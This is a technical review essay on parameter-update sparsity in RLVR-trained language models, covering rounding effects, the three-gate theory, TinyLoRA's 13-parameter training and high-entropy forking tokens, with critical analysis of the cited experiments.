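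Two runs can update the same weights and still have updates with a cosine similarity of zero. For example, if one run changes four weights by +1, +1, +1 and +1, and another changes the same four by +1, −1, +1 and −1, the products of the paired changes sum to zero, which makes the cosine similarity zero.

The 7-billion-parameter pair fits this description closely. Training changed 14.3% of the parameters in one model and 23.3% in the other. If the two sets were independent, they would overlap on 3.3% of all parameters, but they overlapped on 11.5%, about three and a half times as much. Of the shared parameters, 49% rose in one model and fell in the other, about what chance would produce.

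Near-orthogonal updates are not a general feature of RLVR. DeepScaleR, trained on mathematics, and DeepCoder, trained on programming, start from the same base model. Their updates overlap on 18.45% of all parameters, and only 1.92% of all parameters moved in opposite directions, so about 90% of the shared changes had the same sign. If all the changes were equally large, the cosine similarity between the two updates would be about 0.56.

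Cosine similarity can also miss partial agreement. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the 16 strongest directions of two updates, on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same space. Two DPO runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with different seeds scored 0.28, compared with about 0.04 for random directions. Two updates can share strong directions and still have a low cosine similarity if their changes along those directions differ in size or sign.

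Wu and colleagues use orthogonality to explain why RLVR models merge badly. Averaging the weights of the 7-billion-parameter pair gave 63.0% accuracy on the MATH benchmark, below the two models' 72.5% and 80.1% and also below the base model's 71.5%. Orthogonality alone doesn't explain why applying part of each of two useful updates should be worse than applying neither. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found the opposite result with five RLVR models, each trained on a different domain from the same fine-tuned model. Plain averaging was weak, but a method that resolves sign conflicts produced a merged model that scored 81.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, above the mathematics specialist's 77.7%.

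### How on-policy data keeps updates small

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates mainly to training on text that the model already finds likely. On-policy data is the clearest case, but SFT can use such text too. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model samples answers, a check discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. This method left 91.2% of the parameters unchanged in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. RAFT++, which repeats the procedure with fresh samples, left 69.4% unchanged. DPO left 81.4% unchanged when it followed a round of SFT on suitable data. When DPO used text unlike the model's own, it left only about 7% unchanged, similar to ordinary SFT.

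The KL penalty seems to matter much less. In two GRPO runs that started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 69.8% of the parameters were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Mukherjee and colleagues reason that likely text gives small gradients and so requires little change. This can't be the full explanation, because the Adam optimiser rescales small gradients. A property of on-policy sampling that Zhu and colleagues use in their proofs suggests another reason. If a model samples text y with probability p(y), the average gradient of its log-probability is

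Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Raising the probability of everything the model samples would have no effect on average. Only the part of each update that depends on the reward can build up over many steps, and the rest is noise that largely cancels. By contrast, training on text from another source moves the model in a consistent direction until its distribution matches that text.

Unlike SFT, RLVR trains on answers sampled from the model itself and gives each answer a single score. On-policy distillation separates these two differences because it uses on-policy data with a training signal as dense as SFT's. The model being trained, called the student, samples an answer, and a teacher model supplies a next-token distribution at each position for the student to match.

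Sparse updates do not require a sparse reward. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) reports that 63.7% to 83.0% of parameters were unchanged, at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, across seven models trained with on-policy distillation. In the paper's closest comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from DeepScaleR. On-policy distillation left 83.0% of the student's parameters unchanged, while SFT with the same teacher left 26.6%. The ordering was the same under exact equality and several other tolerances.

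The distilled student's weights also changed much less overall. The norm of its update (the square root of the summed squared changes) was 0.049% of the norm of the weights, compared with 0.83% for SFT. Bf16 cannot register a change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight, so a typical change in the distilled model would have been too small to register in most weights.

On-policy data does not guarantee a small update, though. JustRL, another RLVR model trained from the same base model, had an update of 0.50% and kept only 34.7% of its parameters unchanged. On-policy distillation with JustRL as the teacher produced a much smaller update and left 69.8% of the student's parameters unchanged. Across the 13 models that Yu and colleagues measured, the share of unchanged parameters falls almost steadily as the relative size of the update rises, whatever the training method.

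### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues offer a fuller explanation, the three-gate theory, in which on-policy training limits the size of each step, the structure of the pretrained model determines where the step goes, and bf16 rounding hides the smaller changes. Hu and colleagues use the theory to explain their own measurements but do not present it as a new theoretical result.

The first gate is a limit on KL divergence. Zhu and colleagues define an ideal target by multiplying each answer's probability under a reference model by exp(R/β), where R is its reward and β controls how strongly the reward counts, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a sufficiently small step fits the model to this target, the KL divergence between the new and old models is at most about the divergence between the target and the old model. Any limit K on the divergence then limits the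 distance Δ that the parameters move:

‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately

Here μ is the lowest curvature in the directions the update uses. Curvature measures how quickly the model's output distribution changes as the parameters move. Reducing the limit to a quarter halves the permitted distance, and reducing μ to a hundredth makes it ten times longer.

The proof assumes that log-probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, that the step is small, and that μ is above zero. Large networks may have many directions in which the parameters can move with almost no effect on the output. If the update moves the parameters in any of these directions, μ is tiny and the limit is too loose to be useful. Zhu and colleagues think measuring curvature directly would take too much computation for long reasoning texts, so the limit has no known numerical value.

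DAPO has no KL penalty, so the bound on its divergence relies on clipping. If clipping keeps each token's probability ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the divergence is of the order of ε² for small steps. But clipping stops only a token's own gradient, so updates driven by other tokens can still push its ratio outside that range. In the reported DAPO run, the divergence from the base model rose steadily instead of jumping, which is consistent with small steps but does not show that clipping caused them.

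For the second gate, they use the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The strongest k patterns span the matrix's principal subspaces. If θ is the largest angle by which an update ΔW rotates such a subspace, then

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γₖ ≤ √(2δ/μ_W) / γₖ

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the update's largest singular value, γₖ is the gap between the k-th and the next singular value of the original matrix, δ is the layer's share of the KL limit, and μ_W is its lowest curvature. With an update of size 0.01 and a gap of 0.5, the sine is at most 0.02 and the subspace can rotate by no more than 1.1 degrees. No singular value can change by more than 0.01 either. The rotation limit requires a gap above zero, and it is of little use where neighbouring singular values are almost equal.

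These inequalities hold for any update of the given size, including one from SFT or random noise. They show that a small update cannot rotate the principal subspaces far, but not that reinforcement learning avoids those subspaces. Zhu and colleagues argue that a limit on KL divergence favours low-curvature directions, because the parameters can move further in them for the same change in output. That is plausible, but a limit on how far the parameters can move in each direction does not determine the gradient's direction, so the second gate depends on experimental evidence.

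The third gate is the bf16 rounding threshold, which rises with the size of the weight.

### Singular values and principal weights

Zhu and colleagues compared singular values and principal subspaces before and after training in Qwen models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. RLVR barely changed the singular values and rotated the principal subspaces only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. They found the same stability in models trained with reinforcement learning for web search and other agent tasks, and in two models trained on human preferences.

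Zhu and colleagues then looked at individual weights. They identified a matrix's principal weights by computing a low-rank approximation of the matrix and selecting the positions with the largest entries. Earlier research on SFT had found that disturbing these weights sharply reduces reasoning performance, so they use them as a proxy for high curvature. RLVR changed fewer of the principal weights than expected by chance, and more of the weights closest to zero.

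Yu and colleagues repeated these measurements with masks that each covered 10% of a matrix, so the chance level is 10%. The table lists, in order of update size, six models that they trained or examined, all derived from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the relative change in singular values, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Training | Size of update | Parameters unchanged | Changed weights that are principal | Changed weights among the smallest 10% | Change in singular values |
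|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.05% | 83.0% | 5.0% | 36.7% | 1.4 |
| RLVR (DeepScaleR) | 0.07% | 77.9% | 5.3% | 29.7% | 2.0 |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.12% | 69.8% | 5.8% | 22.6% | 3.6 |
| RLVR (JustRL) | 0.50% | 34.7% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 204 |
| SFT with JustRL as teacher | 0.72% | 29.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 14 |
| SFT with DeepScaleR as teacher | 0.83% | 26.6% | 8.8% | 11.8% | 18 |

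The size of the update explains much of the contrast that Zhu and colleagues attribute to the training method. In the table, the small on-policy updates mostly miss the principal weights and the SFT updates do not, which fits their account. But JustRL, an RLVR model, has an update almost as large as the SFT updates and almost the same overlap with the principal weights. Its singular values changed about 14 times as much as those of the SFT model trained with JustRL as teacher. For the two models trained with DeepScaleR as teacher, the SFT update was 17 times as large as the distillation update and changed the singular values 13 times as much.

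Rounding can also make an update appear to avoid principal weights. An entry that is large in the simplified matrix is usually large in the original, and large weights need larger movements before their bf16 values change. Zhu and colleagues found that overlap fell further when they removed the smallest weights from the principal group, and they interpret this as evidence that training avoids principal weights. Rounding would have the same effect, because the weights that remain in the group are larger and therefore harder to change.

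*GCPO* (2026) provides evidence that depends less on which stored values changed, by measuring how much each training step overlaps with the principal subspaces. Spikes in this overlap often came before a decline in validation accuracy. Deliberately amplifying the overlap also lowered accuracy, and stronger amplification lowered it further. These results support the idea that movement in the principal directions is harmful, but the spikes also show that RLVR does not always avoid it.

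### The rotation experiment

To test whether the base model's structure causes the overlap between runs, Zhu and colleagues rewrote parts of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without changing its output. In an attention layer, the value matrix W_V produces vectors that the output matrix W_O later combines. If R is a rotation, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix, then replacing W_V with W_V R and W_O with W_O R has no effect on the layer's output:

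C R (W_O R)ᵀ = C R Rᵀ W_Oᵀ = C W_Oᵀ

where C is the combined value vectors before the change. The individual weights are different, but the layer computes the same function. Zhu and colleagues rotated layer 25 in this way. In layer 20 they combined a rotation with a reordering of the attention heads, the parallel units inside the layer.

They then trained the rewritten model and compared which weights changed with those that changed in a run on the original model. The overlap fell to the chance level in the two rewritten layers but remained high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry is the source of the bias.

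Where the updates land must depend partly on how the model's function is written into individual weights. Both versions of the model in the experiment compute the same function, so neither that function nor the training data can determine the positions by itself.

But the rotation leaves intact much of what the second gate is supposed to depend on. It does not change the matrix's singular values, and the model's curvature is the same in the rotated directions as in the original ones. Plain gradient descent would therefore learn the same change to the layer's function, expressed in rotated coordinates. A comparison of positions could then find only chance overlap even though the two runs had learned the same thing. (Adam would not reproduce the update exactly, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately.) Reordering the heads simply moves every weight to a new position, and Zhu and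 colleagues describe no step that moves the weights back before the comparison.

Rotation also changes which weights are small. For example, a movement of 10⁻⁵ changes the bf16 value of a weight of 0.0001 but not that of a weight of 0.02. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives two weights of about 0.014, and the same movement changes neither. Overlap would fall under either explanation, steering by geometry or rounding, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. A better test would rotate the float32 update back into the original coordinates and compare its direction with that of the original run.

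### How much overlap would rounding produce?

Miahi and Belilovsky showed that in RLVR, weight sizes largely explain how many weights change in a single step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports the same for robot-control models trained without float32 master weights. In those models, the measured share of unchanged weights always exceeded the share calculated from weight sizes and the learning rate. Two runs from one base model start with identical weight sizes, so rounding should also make the sets of weights that change in each run overlap.

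A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the weights in a matrix are normally distributed around zero, and each run moves every weight by an independent, normally distributed amount. A stored value changes if the movement exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight's size. The runs then share only their starting weights.

If each run changes half the weights, the thresholds and the movements have the same distribution. A weight changes in both runs when its threshold is the smallest of three such quantities, which happens a third of the time. Independent choices would give a quarter. For two runs that each change a share p of the weights, the share that changes in both is

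2p − 1 + (2/π) arcsin(a² / (1 + a²)), where a = tan(π(1 − p)/2)

A similar formula covers runs that change different shares. The table applies the model to five of the measured overlaps.

| Comparison | Chance | Rounding model | Measured | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR runs from one base model, Jaccard overlap | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Two DPO runs with different seeds | 36.7% | 63% | 60.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
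| DPO changes also found in PRIME | 23.0% | 75% | 59.1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Distillation changes also found in RLVR (DeepScaleR) | 22.1% | 67% | 67.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| Smaller update of the 7B RLVR pair, changes also found in the larger | 23.3% | 73% | 81% | Wu and colleagues |

The close matches are partly luck. Real weights do not follow an exact bell curve, movements are not equally large everywhere, and the last four measurements use the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, which hides changes to the smallest weights and would lower the model's figures. Even so, rounding could produce most of the overlap in all five comparisons even if training did not favour particular regions.

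Zhu and colleagues cite float32 accumulation against a pure precision explanation, but it does not remove the shared thresholds, since a weight twice as large still has to move about twice as far to cross its threshold. The stripes and their persistence during training are also less decisive than they appear. A row of unusually small weights would produce a stripe in every run, and the stripe would last throughout training because the weights barely change in size.

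The random-movement model predicts that shared changes will agree in sign half the time. This matches the 7-billion-parameter pair but not DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, whose shared changes agree 90% of the time. Those two runs must have had more in common than the sizes of their starting weights. Researchers could test how much of the overlap comes from such common influences by comparing float32 movements between runs, or by measuring overlap only among weights of about the same size.

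## How few parameters are enough to get the gain?

The number of weights that change during training doesn't show how many needed to change, since some may change only because nothing constrains them. Researchers have tested how few parameters are enough by freezing most of a model, or by training only a handful of numbers that adjust all of its weights. In the most extreme successful case, training 13 such numbers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%.

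### Retraining only the weights that moved

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice. After the first run, they marked every weight that had changed. For the second run, they started from the same original model, with the same data, settings and number of updates, but set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero before each update, so only the marked subnetwork could change. They did this with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

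The masked runs scored at least as well on every test. After PRIME training, the masked model solved 72.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the fully trained model solved 69.8%. That is a difference of 12 problems, which could easily be due to chance. Across five DPO tests, the masked model averaged 41.9% and the fully trained model 40.3%. These results are good evidence that freezing the other weights does no harm, but only weak evidence that it helps.

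They also compared the two models weight by weight. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of these matches are automatic, because weights outside the mask did not change in the first run and could not change in the second. If the masks were about as large as the updates in the published DPO and PRIME models (19% and 23% of the weights), 81% and 77% of the weights would have matched automatically. Of the weights that could change, only about 68% and 59% would have matched.

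Every weight matched to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. This is a loose test for small weights, but neighbouring bf16 values above about 0.016 are more than 10⁻⁴ apart, so weights in that range must have ended up identical.

The mask came from a finished run, so it could not have reduced the compute needed for that run. It also does not show whether the selected weights were the only ones that would have worked. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* reports successful training on random 1% subsets of the parameters, which suggests that other weights would have worked too.

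### Choosing the weights in advance

Zhu and colleagues used only the base model to build masks that select which weights to train. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with DAPO, using one of four masks in each run: the half of the weights with the highest principal-weight scores, the other half (the non-principal weights), the small weights, or all weights that were either non-principal or small. As a control, they used a random mask the same size as the fourth. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

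| Weights free to move | Share of weights in linear layers | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal half | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal half | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small weights | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

After 500 steps, the "non-principal or small" mask nearly matches full training, and Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that their theory identifies the weights that matter. However, the random mask is only 1.5 points behind, and almost all of that gap comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. The two masks tie on MATH500, and the random one is slightly ahead on a third set.

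The comparison between the two halves is cleaner because they contain the same number of weights. Training only the principal half gave the lowest score both times, and the model's outputs moved most slowly away from those of the base model. Zhu and colleagues take this as direct confirmation that principal directions are ineffective for reinforcement learning. Rounding could also contribute to this result, because principal weights tend to be large and so are harder to change in bf16.

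### A simpler optimiser changes far fewer weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates each weight by subtracting its gradient multiplied by a learning rate that all weights share, whereas Adam also rescales each weight's gradient. Under SGD, a weight with tiny gradients therefore barely moves. Engineers have long considered SGD unsuitable for training large language models, at least when the model learns from supplied text.

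Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do We Need Adam?* that SGD works about as well in RLVR as AdamW, the usual version of Adam. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Over six mathematics and science tests, the larger Qwen model averaged 70.0% with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW, while the smaller one averaged 56.8% with SGD and 58.2% with AdamW. On programming tests, the smaller model scored 8.7 points higher with SGD on a single attempt.

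AdamW changed about 9% of the larger Qwen model's weights, while SGD changed about 0.01%. The paper's headline figure for SGD is "fewer than 0.02%", but its range across experiments is 0.02% to 0.46%. SGD's updates were still sparse after 500 steps on a collection of puzzles that grow harder as the model improves. By then it had changed 0.16% of the smaller model's weights, compared with 13.3% for AdamW.

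These counts again use the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, so they exclude smaller changes. Billions of those changes could together affect the output. To show that 0.02% of the weights account for the gain, someone would have to restore all the others to their starting values and test the model again.

Mukherjee and colleagues had expected SGD to do well because the usual gradient size, which Adam divides by, varied far less between parameters in RLVR than in SFT, with a standard deviation 22 times smaller. But gradients are smaller overall in RLVR, which also lowers the standard deviation, and the choice of optimiser depends on the relative differences between parameters. If gradients were nearly the same size everywhere, SGD with a suitable learning rate would take almost the same steps as RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and would change about as many weights. RMSProp changed 13.5% of the larger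 Qwen model's weights, more than a thousand times as many as SGD did. The gradients must therefore differ greatly in size, and RLVR seems able to succeed without changing weights with small gradients.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA writes the update as a product of two small matrices, which limits the update's rank rather than the number of weights it changes. "LoRA Without Regret", a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that Zhu and colleagues cite, found that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Full training produces updates of nearly full rank, so if this finding holds, most of that rank is unnecessary for the gain.

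Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to test their claim about principal directions. A variant called PiSSA starts its two small matrices from the strongest singular directions of the original weights, so training acts on those directions first, which is supposed to help in SFT. They compared PiSSA with ordinary LoRA on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model at ranks 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates, for 200 steps each. They repeated the comparison at rank 64 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. PiSSA gave no clear gain in any setting, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA was more stable.

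That is evidence against large movements along the principal directions. But the smallest successful adapters work entirely within those directions, so useful updates don't have to avoid them.

### How TinyLoRA gets down to 13 numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains one number for every row and every column of each matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of about 3 million for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, reduces this number in four steps.

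1. It takes a frozen weight matrix W and computes its strongest r singular directions. These give a matrix U of output directions, a matrix V of input directions and a diagonal matrix Σ of strengths. Morris and colleagues found that r = 2 worked best.

2. It places a small r × r matrix R between them, so that the new weights are W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, stops here and trains R. With r = 2, R has four entries, however large W is.

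3. It replaces R with a sum of fixed random matrices, R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ, and trains only the multipliers v₁ to vᵤ. If u = 1, a single number sets how far the matrix moves along one randomly chosen pattern.

4. It lets several weight matrices share the same multipliers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in total. One multiplier per matrix makes 196 trainable numbers, and sharing each multiplier among about 15 matrices brings the total down to 13. If all the matrices share one multiplier, the total is one.

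TinyLoRA therefore limits the whole model to moving in a small set of directions, rather than updating only a small subnetwork. Changing one multiplier changes nearly every entry of every matrix that uses it, except where the change is too small for the number format to register.

### What 13 numbers achieved

Morris and colleagues first trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 math word problems of GSM8K. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, sampled four answers per problem and made three passes through the data. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaged over three random seeds.

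Starting from 76% accuracy, reinforcement learning gained about 4 points with one trainable parameter, and reached 91% with 13 and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the data set's own solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million.

The starting accuracy is a weak point. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues list 88.2% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark, a figure taken from earlier work. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters on harder problems gained only 3.6 points on GSM8K, and the SFT scores of 83% and 84% would be losses. The untrained model's score differs by 12 points between the two set-ups, so some of the reported gain may come from learning to present the answer in the form the checker accepts.

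The second set of experiments is more informative because it uses harder problems. Morris and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems and averaged their scores over six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The percentages in brackets show how much of full training's gain each adapter achieved. Where a column heading has two sizes, the first applies to the 7-billion-parameter models and the second to the 3-billion-parameter model.

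| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | 100,352 or 129,024 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (66%) | 53.2 (87%) | 54.4 (95%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (29%) | 45.0 (80%) | 46.1 (88%) | 46.9 (93%) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | – | 43.7 (29%) | 52.8 (70%) | 55.0 (80%) | 59.5 |

The scores in the "untrained" and "all weights" columns come from the earlier work, so the shares of the gain compare runs by two different groups. Even so, training a few hundred parameters gave most of the gain in all three models.

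TinyLoRA adapters succeed even though every update lies within the two strongest singular directions of each matrix, which Zhu and colleagues call misaligned with reinforcement learning. PiSSA's collapses may therefore be due more to how far it moved the model along such directions than to the directions themselves.

### Extracting the useful part afterwards

Researchers can also extract a small core from an update after training, without training the model further. In *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the base model from the fully trained model to get the update. They then project the update onto a space built from the base model's singular directions and discard everything outside it. This leaves a compact matrix that describes how training rewired those directions. For scale, a 312 × 312 core would have 0.58% as many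 entries as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

Zhang and colleagues report that keeping the updates to about 0.58% of parameters can preserve over 99% of the trained model's performance, across several model families and sizes. In mathematics, models with only these updates also did better than the fully trained ones when allowed many attempts. On an in-house model trained for programming tasks, the method improved scores on six of seven benchmarks. These improvements suggest that some of the changes made by full training were useless or harmful.

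Like the mask from a finished run, this core is available only after full training. "Over 99% of performance" also includes performance the base model already had, so the share of the gain retained can be lower. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a reduced model at 79.2% keeps 99% of the performance but 96% of the gain.

### What 208 bits can hold

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. Anyone who has the base model and the recipe for the fixed random matrices can rebuild the trained model from those 26 bytes. Choosing the best of seven learning rates adds less than three bits. 26 letters are too few to describe a method for solving word problems, so almost everything the trained model uses to solve them must already be in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the knowledge and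 only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers.

With 208 bits, training can select any of 2²⁰⁸ models, or about 4 × 10⁶², and those models may behave very differently, so the argument does not depend on the bits having a small effect. But all of these models lie along a few directions that were fixed at random before training, independently of the task. Good performance somewhere along those directions therefore has to come from the structure of the base model. This does not settle whether reaching that performance counts as gaining a new ability.

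A small update also cannot memorise much, and this has a precise form. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. With 208 bits, 7,500 problems, δ = 0.05 and a large n, the subtracted term is about 0.10. A model that solves 95% of the training problems should then solve at least 85% of new problems of the same kind. For a rank-1 LoRA with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the term is about 47. Since accuracy cannot fall below zero, that guarantees nothing.

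Zhu, Alur and Kang applied this to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. They first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA and RLVR, then used on-policy distillation to train a student through TinyLoRA, and finally rounded the student's few trained parameters to save more bits. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and in all four fields their guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. Small updates can therefore work outside mathematics. But the teacher found the solutions with far more trainable parameters, so the results don't show that training with as few parameters as the student would have found them without the teacher.

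Their results also complicate the usual explanation for why SFT needs larger updates. Morris and colleagues argue that a worked solution contains many bits, most of them irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that SFT has to store them all. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward receives at most one bit per answer, so their GSM8K run, with 90,000 sampled answers, provided at most 90,000 bits, all about whether the answers were correct. On-policy distillation provides a much denser signal, yet TinyLoRA models trained with it on mathematics problems reached training rewards about 10% higher than those trained with direct RLVR. A tiny adapter can evidently learn from a dense signal if the text comes from the model itself. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on a model's own outputs.

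### Where small updates fall short

The results depend heavily on the model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance on GSM8K. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, but reached 85% with 500. In a comparison of 3-billion-parameter models with 100 trainable parameters each, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%. One possible reason, according to Morris and colleagues, is that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. In that case, the gain from training 13 parameters would reflect something closer to memory than to skill. The guarantee for new problems would not rule this out, because it covers only what the update itself could have memorised.

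Larger models need fewer trainable parameters to get the same share of the gain. On the harder problems, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model got two-thirds of the full gain from training 13 parameters, while the 3-billion-parameter version got less than a third from training 16. Morris and colleagues expect that training a handful of parameters could be enough for trillion-parameter models on many tasks, but they tested no models near that size.

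Larger gains require training more parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Math gained the most from full training, 22 points, but training 196 parameters gave it only 29% of that. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.3% to 20.0% with 196 parameters, 30.0% with about 100,000, and 40.0% with full training. The information argument weakens as the parameter count grows, because 100,000 16-bit parameters can hold 200 kilobytes, enough for a short textbook. Training that many still gave the model only four-fifths of its average gain from full training.

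The missing gain may still not require storing that much information. Extra parameters also make a good solution easier to find, and the distilled students show that a better training signal can improve results with the same few parameters. The parameter count at which direct training succeeds is therefore only an upper limit on how much information the gain requires.

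## What are high-entropy forking tokens?

Reinforcement learning also seems to have local effects on the text a model writes, and research on these effects often starts from token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. When a model writes out its reasoning, it is nearly certain of most tokens before it samples them and uncertain at only a minority of positions. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues called the tokens at the most uncertain positions forking tokens and trained models on those tokens alone. The uncertainty is easy to measure again, but the name also implies that the model's choice at these positions steers its reasoning, which seems to be true of only some of the tokens.

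### How the uncertainty is distributed

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and calculated the entropy at more than a million token positions. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 nats at 20%.

An entropy below 0.01 means that one token had a probability of more than 99.8%, so the next token was nearly certain at half of all positions. A 60:40 choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.67. Wang and colleagues chose the 20% figure by setting the threshold at the 80th percentile, but the uneven spread of uncertainty is an empirical finding. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar skew in two other collections of mathematical reasoning, but focuses on the top 0.5% of tokens, which have entropies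 above about 1.55 in one collection and 1.60 in the other.

A short invented argument shows where the uncertainty tends to be:

> Suppose n is an even whole number with n² = 90. Then n² is divisible by 4. However, 90 is not divisible by 4, since 90 = 4 × 22 + 2.

Entropy would probably be high at "Suppose", "However" and "since", which could easily have been "Assume", "But" and "because". It would be close to zero at "ible" after "divis", if the model's vocabulary splits the word there, and at the final "2", which follows from the arithmetic.

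The word "divisible" appears twice, and its entropy would differ between the two positions. The model could also write "even" or "a multiple of 4" after "Then n² is", but few other words fit after "However, 90 is not". A fixed list of words therefore cannot identify the forking tokens.

Wang and colleagues ranked tokens by their average entropy across many positions, including only tokens that occurred more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages include "wait", "unless", "thus", "suppose" and "because". Those with the lowest averages are mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found the same types of token at the two extremes in a separate sample of over a million tokens.

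### Changing the temperature only at forking tokens

To test whether forking tokens act as forks, Wang and colleagues used one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 and another everywhere else. They kept one temperature at 1, varied the other, and compared average scores on the two AIME sets.

Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better scores than raising it at other tokens, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that forking tokens benefit from a relatively high temperature, which lets the model branch into different lines of reasoning.

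Much of this contrast follows from how temperature works. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Halving the temperature reduces the unlikely token's probability to 0.0001, which hardly affects the text. Doubling the temperature raises it to about 0.09, so across 1,000 such positions the expected number of unlikely tokens rises from 10 to 91. If most of those tokens are mistakes, the answer soon becomes incoherent. At a 60:40 position, the same changes give probabilities of about 69:31 and 55:45, and both tokens were plausible to begin with.

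The experiment establishes a causal effect, because the model's weights stayed the same and only the location of the randomness changed. Randomness at the uncertain positions as a group helps the model, while extra randomness elsewhere harms it. But the experiment does not establish that a typical forking token affects the answer. The scores could look the same if one forking token in a hundred were decisive and the rest were choices between synonyms.

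### What happens to the pattern during training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether RLVR changes where a model is uncertain. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO and had the final model write 16 answers to each question in six mathematics benchmarks. They then ran earlier versions over the same text and marked the 20% of positions where each version was most uncertain. The table shows how many of these positions each version shared with the base model and with the final model.

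| Training step, as published | Shared with base model | Shared with final model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86.67% |
| 16 | 98.92% | 86.71% |
| 112 | 98.70% | 86.83% |
| 160 | 93.04% | 90.64% |
| 480 | 93.02% | 90.65% |
| 800 | 93.03% | 90.64% |
| 864 | 87.45% | 96.61% |
| 840 | 87.22% | 97.07% |
| 1280 | 87.09% | 97.34% |
| 1360 | 86.67% | 100% |

Two random selections of 20% would share about 20% of their positions, so an overlap of 86.67% after 1,360 steps means that the base model's entropy pattern remained mostly intact. A KL penalty cannot explain this, because DAPO does not use one.

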